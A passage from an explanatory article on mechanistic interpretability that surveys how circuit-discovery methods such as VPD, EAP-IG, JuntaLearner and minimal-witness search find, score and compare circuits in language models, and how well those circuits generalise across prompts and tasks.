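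In the bracket prediction, an ordinary test would have missed a necessary part. When the researchers removed the outputs of layer 1's attention from the full model at the last token, the probability of ">" fell from 0.547 to 0.015. When they removed the same subcomponents from the 158-part circuit and used the importances as masks, the probability stayed close to 1, so this test would have marked them as unnecessary. Under adversarial masks, the probability fell to 0.021, close to the full model's result.

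The sizes don't isolate the adversary's effect, because the search for the six-part "her" circuit penalized each unit of importance about 11 times as heavily as the search for the 150-part one. For the bracket, the penalty was only twice as high, and the circuit was still about 11 times smaller. The adversary probably accounts for much of the difference, but measuring how much would require a comparison with equal penalties.

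Both circuits for "her" also match the model's output distribution poorly. The search rewards a high probability for "her", but the model gives it 0.586. With the importances as masks, the KL divergence would be about 0.32 nats for the small circuit and more than 2.4 for the large one, even if each circuit divided the remaining probability exactly as the model does. The larger circuit is more robust, but it gives "her" far too high a probability.

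The small circuits do contain real parts of the mechanism. The six subcomponents for "her" also predict "her" when "lady" replaces "princess". The subcomponents for "his" make the model predict "his" even on the princess prompt. In the full model, ablating just one of the subcomponents that carry the princess's gender changes the top answer from "her" to "his".

### From one input to a whole task

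VPD selects subcomponents separately for each token, so its counts of 205 and 150 are not directly comparable with Ahmad and colleagues' 3,213 singular directions for a whole task, and the models also differ.

Of the 150 subcomponents in the circuit for the princess pronoun prompt, 95 also appear at the same position in the 160-member circuit for the prince prompt, so together the two circuits have 150 + 160 − 95 = 215 members. A circuit for the whole pronoun task would also have to cover other nouns, verbs and sentence lengths, so it could be much larger than the circuit for any single prompt.

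Robustness determines whether combining circuits in this way is valid. If S₁ is the circuit for input x₁ and S₂ the circuit for x₂, the combined circuit should still work on both:

f(x₁ | S₁) ≈ f(x₁ | S₁ ∪ S₂) and f(x₂ | S₂) ≈ f(x₂ | S₁ ∪ S₂)

For x₁, adding S₂ only restores some subcomponents that x₁ doesn't need. A fully robust decomposition allows this by definition, but a circuit that works only when everything else is off may fail when another circuit is turned on. Bushnaq and colleagues hope to explain whole tasks, and eventually the whole model, by combining explanations of single inputs, but they don't know whether their current decomposition is robust enough.

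### Counting dimensions with gradients

Gradients offer another way to count dimensions in weight space. The gradient of a loss has one number for every weight, so it is a direction in that space. In 2025, Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey introduced local loss landscape decomposition, which learns a set of low-rank directions in weight space. For each input, a few of these directions should be enough to rebuild the gradient of a loss that compares the model's output with a reference output. Like VPD, the method counts per input, but it measures the effect of small changes to the weights instead of removing parts of them.

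The spectral method in *Beyond Patching* counts directions separately for each task. The researchers took 100 examples of the task, wrote five paraphrases of each, and averaged the gradient of the task loss over the five to reduce the influence of wording. They then applied singular value decomposition to the 100 averaged gradients, separately for the attention and MLP weights of each layer, and kept the leading directions that account for 95% of the sum of squared singular values.

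A single MLP layer in GPT-2 small has about 4.7 million weights, but 100 gradients can span at most 100 dimensions, so they cover a tiny fraction of the layer's weight space whatever the task. A small number of dimensions is evidence of a compact mechanism only if it stays well below the number of examples and stops growing when the experimenter adds more examples.

The researchers use these dimensions mainly to rank 168 larger units (144 attention heads and 24 MLP matrices). A unit scores highly if the gradients in its part of the layer agree in direction and it has a large share of the leading directions for its size. On the indirect-object task, the ten highest-ranked heads all belong to the hand-found circuit. To test the ranking, the researchers replaced the outputs of the top-ranked heads with outputs from counterfactual prompts, which the search had not used, and measured how quickly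 performance fell. On six tasks, the ranking did about as well as edge attribution patching, or better.

Gradients can still mislead about which weights the model uses. A weight of zero contributes nothing to the output, but its gradient can be large if increasing it would change the loss. When the model is almost certain of the right answer, the gradient of that answer's log probability is close to zero, even for weights the model needs to produce it. *Beyond Patching* therefore describes its subspaces as aids to interpretation that need their own causal tests.

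## Whether small circuits hold across prompts, tasks and larger models

Researchers find a circuit using a particular set of prompts, but they usually present it as the mechanism for a task. A circuit for "Mary and John" sentences might depend on one template, and its parts might be just as important for unrelated tasks. Recent studies have tested both possibilities in models with up to 8 billion weights. Small circuits often hold up less well than their scores on the original prompts suggest, and how they fail depends on the unit counted.

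### Do the same parts recur?

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compares the circuits of individual prompts on six tasks: two-digit addition, Boolean expressions, indirect object identification, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and the easy and hard parts of ARC, a set of school science questions. The five models are two versions each of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, plus Qwen3 4B. Each has 234 to 1,188 components and 229,376 to 350,208 MLP neurons.

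For each of 1,000 prompts per task, the researchers ranked all the units with EAP-IG or RelP and kept the top 10%. The task circuit S_P contains the units that appear in at least a share P of these single-prompt circuits. Then

reuse = average over prompts of (units in both the prompt's circuit and S_P) ÷ (units in the prompt's circuit)

Suppose four prompts have the circuits {A, B}, {A, C}, {A, B} and {A, D}. At P = 50%, the task circuit is {A, B} and reuse is 75%. At P = 75%, the task circuit is only {A} and reuse is 50%. If each prompt's 10% were chosen at random, almost no unit would appear in half the circuits, so reuse would be close to zero.

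A unit can recur without mattering, so the researchers also set the whole task circuit to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new prompts. For comparison, they removed a random control set of the same size and mix of units from outside the circuit:

necessity = (accuracy without the control set − accuracy without the circuit) ÷ accuracy of the full model

For specificity, they compared the damage from a task's own circuit with the damage from the circuits of the other five tasks:

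specificity gap = accuracy lost without the task's own circuit − average accuracy lost without another task's circuit

The table gives the results for P = 50%.

| Unit | Ranking method | Median reuse | Mean necessity | Mean specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
| Components | RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points |
| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points |
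| MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points |

The same components recur across prompts, but removing another task's components hurts performance on a task about as much as removing its own. Circuits of neurons are much more specific to their task, but they contain only a small part of the neurons that the ranking selects on any one prompt. Mean ablation gave the same pattern.

Reuse also depends on the cutoff. For components ranked by EAP-IG, mean reuse falls to 60.8% if a unit must appear in 85% of the circuits, and to 38.5% if it must appear in all of them. For neurons, reuse is practically zero at the 85% cutoff.

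### Why large units look consistent and small ones sparse

Components look most consistent in Gemma 2 2B, where reuse with EAP-IG is 91% to 100% on every task. Much of this follows from the model's size. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP layers and 208 attention heads. A single-prompt circuit has 24 components, and EAP-IG selects MLP layers for 20 to 24 of them, depending on the task. If it picked 22 of the 26 MLP layers at random for each prompt, each layer would still be in about 85% of the circuits, far above the 50% cutoff. The high reuse therefore mainly shows that EAP-IG ranks MLP layers above attention heads.

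The other two measures have the same problem in Gemma. Zeroing more than 20 of its 26 MLP layers would probably ruin any task, whichever task's circuit they came from, so a small specificity gap is almost inevitable. A properly matched control set is also impossible, because too few MLP layers remain outside the circuit.

This can't be the whole explanation for Llama and Qwen, where heads make up half to three quarters of the EAP-IG circuits. MLP layers are still heavily overrepresented in these circuits. In Llama 3.2 3B, they are 4% of the components but 26% to 49% of each circuit. An MLP layer contains thousands of neurons and contributes to many computations, so it is likely to affect almost any prediction.

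Measuring circuits in large units can also hide differences between prompts. Each MLP layer in Gemma 2 2B has 9,216 neurons. If two prompts each rely on a hundred neurons in the same layer, with none in common, their circuits will still appear to overlap when each layer is counted as a single component.

The neuron circuits are small partly because different prompts select different neurons. In Gemma 2 2B, the top 10% for a single prompt contains about 24,000 neurons, but the average task circuit has 2,242, under 1% of the model's neurons. A task circuit keeps only the neurons shared by at least half of the prompts, so it is smaller when the prompts have fewer neurons in common. The experiment tested only the removal of these neurons, so it doesn't show that they are enough to do the task.

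The researchers repeated the experiment on Gemma 2 2B with SAE features from the residual stream. Features were about as specific as neurons, and their mean reuse was 17.3%, compared with 9.4% for neurons. Most of the difference came from addition, where reuse was 4% for neurons and 41% for features. SAEs with four times as many features didn't increase reuse further.

The average feature circuit had 226 members, about a tenth as many as the neuron circuit. But the researchers started with 10% of all the neurons and only 10% of the features whose activation differed between the ordinary and the counterfactual prompt. The starting lists for neurons were therefore 8 to 22 times longer, so the tenfold difference is weak evidence that features give smaller circuits.

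### Templates and names

In the indirect-object task, removing the 256 features that at least half of the prompts share left Gemma's accuracy at 100%, but removing the top 10% of features for each prompt separately lowered the log probability of the right name by 12 to 20 nats. The researchers conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary from prompt to prompt, though the comparison isn't quite equal because the separate removals took out at least four times as many features.

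This is compatible with the circuit of heads that Wang and colleagues found. A name mover head can copy "Mary" on one prompt and "Tom" on another, so the same head recurs even though the name it copies changes. A feature that represents "Mary" would be useful on only some of the prompts.

### Does the circuit belong to one task?

The circuits that EAP-IG selects for two different tasks have an average overlap of 0.56 (shared units divided by all the units in either circuit). The circuits that EAP-IG and RelP select for the same task have an overlap of only 0.23. The ranking method therefore affects which units are in these circuits more than the task does.

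Components that belong to only one of two tasks' circuits might be specific to that task. To test this, the researchers took the components that were in every single-prompt circuit of one task but not of another, and removed them separately. Removing the components exclusive to addition eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition and an average of 25% on other tasks. For the remaining five tasks, removing the exclusive components harmed other tasks about as much as the task itself, or more.

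Seventeen components of Llama 3.2 3B were in the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks. Fourteen were MLP layers and three were attention heads. One head mostly attends to the marker at the start of the text, and the other two attend to the relevant tokens, regardless of the task.

Two tasks may share components because they use the same algorithm. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* says earlier work interpreted shared components this way, including a 2024 study in which GPT-2 Medium's indirect-object circuit shared 78% of its heads with the circuit for a task about coloured objects. The overlap between addition and science questions suggests that tasks may also share components because some components serve nearly everything the model does. Distinguishing between these explanations requires comparing unrelated tasks.

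### Other phrasings of the same task

A stricter test is to find a circuit on one version of a task and run it on another. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) built 32 versions of four tasks. They changed the grammar (active or passive sentences), the complexity (two or three people) or the subject matter (names or single letters), but not the rule that gives the right answer. They tested GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

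For each version, they ranked the edges with EAP-IG on 600 prompts, kept the top 5% and replaced the others with their counterfactual values. For two versions i and j, they then measured

shortfall(i → j) = faithfulness of j's own circuit on j − faithfulness of i's circuit on j

A transfer fails if the shortfall is larger than the variation they would expect from the choice of 200 test prompts.

| Task | Pairs tested | Transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
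|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Three quarters of the pairs come from entity binding, so the total mostly reflects that task. A typical prompt says that a key is in box D and a rose is in box C, then stops just before naming the object in box D. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a circuit found on questions about the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on such questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Circuits for neighbouring positions shared more edges and transferred better.

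On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, six of the seven pairs transferred in one direction only, and the seventh didn't transfer in either. One-way transfer can happen if one version requires everything the other does and more, or if the two mechanisms partly overlap. On sequence completion, where the model continues a pattern it has seen, every pair transferred in all three models, so a change of wording doesn't always change the circuit.

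The test counts any shortfall larger than sampling noise as a failure, even if the circuit still recovers most of the score. The number of failures therefore measures how often circuits differ, but how much the difference matters depends on the size of the shortfall. Edge overlap is a poor substitute for the test, since its median was nearly the same for pairs that transferred both ways (0.54) and pairs that transferred only one way (0.55).

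The circuits that fail to transfer are also fairly large. Five percent of the edges is about 1,600 in GPT-2 small, more than the hand-found circuit has, and roughly 80,000 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 1,024 heads. Their failure therefore doesn't come from pruning so extreme that it removed a few important edges.

Rai and colleagues also tested whether a standard search would detect that its prompts came from two different tasks. They searched for one circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using equal numbers of addition and entity-binding prompts.

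| Prompts used in the search | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |

The mixed circuit matches each specialised circuit on its own task, with no more edges than either. Of its edges, 28% are in both specialised circuits, 15% only in the one for addition, 55% only in the one for entity binding, and 2% in neither. It looks like two mechanisms joined together, which can't be seen from its high faithfulness. It also keeps only 43% of the addition circuit's edges yet does just as well on addition, so the addition circuit must have contained edges it didn't need.

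If a model can use several mechanisms for a single task, averaging the edge scores over all the task's prompts will combine those mechanisms. Rai and colleagues propose first grouping prompts with similar edge scores, then searching for a circuit for each group. They treat the groups as hypotheses about different mechanisms, to be tested by running each circuit on prompts from the other groups.

### Circuits for single prompts

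At its limit, this approach gives each prompt its own circuit. A task circuit that works on a prompt is also a circuit for that prompt, so by the same standard, the smallest circuit for the prompt can't be larger than the smallest one for the task, though it can be harder to find. In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2026) looked for circuits of 1,000 edges on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. Circuits built by ranking edges on one prompt at a time recovered less than 50% of the model's performance on average, while a circuit built from scores averaged over the task recovered about 65%. They attribute the gap to noise in the gradients, which averaging reduces, and to combined effects of edges, which scores for single edges leave out.

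Ordinary faithfulness is also unreliable for one prompt, because the difference between the full model's score and the counterfactual score can be very small. On one marketing question, the full model scored −0.04, the counterfactual prompt −0.16 and the circuit 0.10. The usual formula gives a faithfulness of 2.15. Wu and Barez replace it with

NDF = 1 − min( |L(model) − L(circuit)| ÷ |L(model) − L(counterfactual)|, 1 )

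where L is the task score and NDF stands for normalised deviation faithfulness. It penalises scores above and below the model's equally. In the example, the circuit is further from the model than the counterfactual prompt is, so its NDF is 0.

To find better circuits, they wrote nine paraphrases of each prompt, ranked the edges separately on all ten versions and built a circuit from each ranking. They then tested the ten circuits on the original prompt and kept the best. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, circuits chosen this way reached an average NDF of 0.6 with 5,000 of the 386,713 edges in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct (1.3%). Circuits built from the original prompt's ranking alone needed about 200,000 edges (51.7%) to reach the same level.

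Picking the best of ten candidates raises the average score even if the candidates differ only by luck. If the scores were random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, a single candidate would average 0.5 and the best of ten 0.91. The circuit is also scored on the same prompt used to select it, with no separate test. The 1.3% figure therefore shows that small circuits with fairly similar output exist for these questions, but not that the model answers the question through those edges.

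Wu and Barez give two reasons to think the selection isn't only luck. For one indirect-object prompt, they compared the task circuit with the circuits from the prompt and its paraphrases. All of these 500-edge circuits shared 66 edges, which suggests a common core, though 87% of each circuit lay outside it. They also used SAEs to find gender features in GPT-2 small's circuits for 32 prompts with a strong gender bias. Removing the features in the circuit with the highest NDF reduced the bias by 0.81 logits on average, compared with 0.23 for the circuit with the lowest. In probability, even the larger reduction was only 0.06, from a bias of 0.54.

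### Backup parts

Keeping parts and removing parts can yield different circuits because models have backups that take over when other parts are removed, like the backup name movers in GPT-2 small. McGrath and colleagues named this self-repair the Hydra effect in 2023.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prevent self-repair, as in their test on the name movers, by holding some later components at their original values. They call these components witnesses. For the set M of components under test and a set W of witnesses, the effect of removal is

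score with everything intact − score with M at its counterfactual values and W at its original values

Nobody knows in advance which components are backups, so the method averages this effect over many choices of M and W. Trying every choice is impossible, so a trained program, JuntaLearner, searches for sets of heads with large effects. It starts with large sets, which can include both a head and its backup, and gradually moves to smaller ones. One run ranks all the heads, and the user can take a circuit of any size from that ranking.

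They assess a ranking by the faithfulness of its circuits, by the share of the task score lost without them ("kill") and by a specificity score:

net = min(1, kill) − average over other tasks of max(0, kill on that task)

Suppose removing ten heads gives a kill of 0.9 on the target task and of 0.4, 0.2, 0 and −0.2 on four others. The negative value counts as zero, so that an improvement on one task doesn't offset damage to another. The average damage across the four other tasks is 0.15, and the net score is 0.9 − 0.15 = 0.75.

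### One number for a whole curve

Each of these properties changes with the size of the circuit. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller and colleagues published in 2025, reduces the faithfulness curve to two summary scores. If f(s) is the faithfulness of a circuit that keeps a share s of the parts, then

CPR = ∫ f(s) ds and CMD = ∫ |1 − f(s)| ds, for s from 0 to 1

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better. Suppose one method has a faithfulness of zero up to 10% of the parts and exactly 1 from there on. Its CPR is 0.9 and its CMD is 0.1. If another method's faithfulness jumps to 1.2 at the same point and stays there, its CPR is better, at 1.08, but its CMD is worse, at 0.28. CPR suits a search for circuits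 that do the task well, and CMD suits a search for circuits that copy the model.

Neither score distinguishes well between very small circuits. If a method needs 1% of the parts instead of 2% for perfect faithfulness, both scores change by only 0.01. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore propose the circuit recognition score (CRS), which caps the curve at 1 and averages it over circuit size on a logarithmic scale, so that each doubling counts equally. If the smallest circuit tested has 0.1% of the parts, the same improvement raises CRS by about 0.10.

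The choice of metric can reverse the ranking of two methods. On subject–verb agreement in Qwen3-1.7B, one method recovered the behaviour from the smallest circuits onwards, while another recovered none of it until the circuit included about 1% of the parts, and then overshot. The method that started late scored better on CPR (1.01 against 0.94) and CMD, but the one that started early scored better on CRS (0.76 against 0.59).

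The next table gives the average CRS over five tasks in each of GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B. All the circuits consist of attention heads. The kill and net scores cover circuits of up to about 25 heads, which is 17% of the heads in GPT-2 small and 2.4% in Llama-3.1-8B. JuntaLearner used one configuration per model. Matryoshka Attribution is also trained, by ablating everything outside the circuit. EAP-IG and single-head replacement rank heads by their signed effects.

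| Ranking method | Faithfulness | Kill | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Replacing one head at a time | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| EAP-IG | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.29 |

Matryoshka Attribution is nearly as good as JuntaLearner at finding sufficient circuits, but its circuits are less necessary and less specific. This fits how the two methods learn, since JuntaLearner removes the circuit itself during training. EAP-IG matched the best methods on removal for four of the five tasks in Qwen3-1.7B, but its net score was negative on three tasks. It ranks many of the same heads highly across tasks, so much of the damage from removing them is not specific to one task.

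JuntaLearner is hardly better than replacing one head at a time, even though single replacements ignore backups. Witnesses also helped less than the indirect-object example suggests. Holding all the eligible later heads fixed lowered all three scores in GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B, while in Qwen3-1.7B it improved specificity but lowered the other two. JuntaLearner's clearest advantage for larger models is speed. On Llama-3.1-8B's slowest task, training took about 15 minutes, compared with 97 minutes for replacing every head in turn.

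On the benchmark's own test, which also includes MLP layers, Matryoshka Attribution had a higher CPR than JuntaLearner but a worse CMD, averaging about 0.92 against 0.24 over twelve combinations of model and task. Most of Matryoshka Attribution's lead in CPR came from circuits that scored higher than the full model.

### Many circuits can pass the same test

Even with the same prompts, units and ablation, there may be more than one circuit. Repeated runs of mask learning had already given different circuits, but an unreliable search could have caused the differences. Tsui and colleagues tried to collect as many separate minimal circuits as possible in Qwen3-1.7B, which has 476 components (448 attention heads and 28 MLP layers). They used ten MMLU subjects on which the model usually prefers the right answer to a chosen wrong one.

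A subset passes if

KL(full model ‖ subset) < 0.2 × KL(full model ‖ every component replaced)

The replacement values come from another prompt of the same task. A subset has to eliminate more than 80% of the KL divergence that results from replacing everything. For example, if replacing everything gives a KL divergence of 2 nats, the subset has to stay below 0.4 nats.

A search that rewards any passing subset can keep unnecessary parts, and one that also penalises size tends to find only one small circuit. Tsui and colleagues prove that no method that scores each proposed subset in isolation can recover all the minimal sets on every task, because a single pass or fail doesn't show whether a smaller subset would also pass.

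Their method, Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning, therefore compares the proposals in a batch. It assumes that if a subset passes, every larger subset containing it also passes. Each passing proposal earns credit for the subsets that contain it but no other passing proposal in the batch. If {A, B} and {A, B, C} both pass, {A, B, C} earns nothing, because every subset that contains it also contains {A, B}. If {D, E} also passes, it earns credit, as would a larger passing proposal that contained none of the others. The assumption sometimes fails in real models because an added component can interfere with the others, so the researchers count only circuits that fail the test when any single component is removed.

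The study shows the results for three of the subjects in detail.

| Subject | Circuits found | Median size | Share of all components | Components used in any circuit | Components in every circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 55 | 11.6% | 189 | 7 |
| B | 10 | 67 | 14.1% | 230 | 15 |
| C | 8 | 49 | 10.3% | 136 | 10 |

On subject A, a typical component in the table appears in only about 4 of the 14 circuits. Any one of these circuits, if published as the circuit for the subject, would omit more than two thirds of the components that appear in the others.

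There are probably more circuits for this test than the method found. On logical formulas with about 18 known minimal sets each, it found 12 on average.

Different circuits can be parts of the same mechanism. If ten components each closed a tenth of the KL gap and a circuit had to close at least 80% of it, any eight components would pass and no seven would, so there would be 45 minimal circuits of the same size. No component would be in all 45, although the full model would use all ten. If a circuit had to close the whole gap, there would be only one. Some of the variety among circuits in Qwen3-1.7B could come from the 20% of the gap that a circuit can leave open and still pass.

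The circuits are also partly specific to the prompts used to find them. They closed more than 80% of the gap on those prompts, but only 38% on average on other questions from the same subjects. Choosing the same number of components by attribution score or weight size gave far worse results on those other questions.

In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the data allow only one value for it. Méloux and colleagues asked in 2025 whether mechanistic interpretability meets this condition. The test clearly doesn't identify a single circuit in Qwen3-1.7B, but it may still identify a smaller set of components. If adding parts never makes a passing subset fail, the model can't pass without the components that are in every minimal circuit, whichever others are kept. Finding more circuits can only shorten the list of these components, so at most 7 of the 476 components would be indispensable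 on subject A, while the circuits that pass have about 55.
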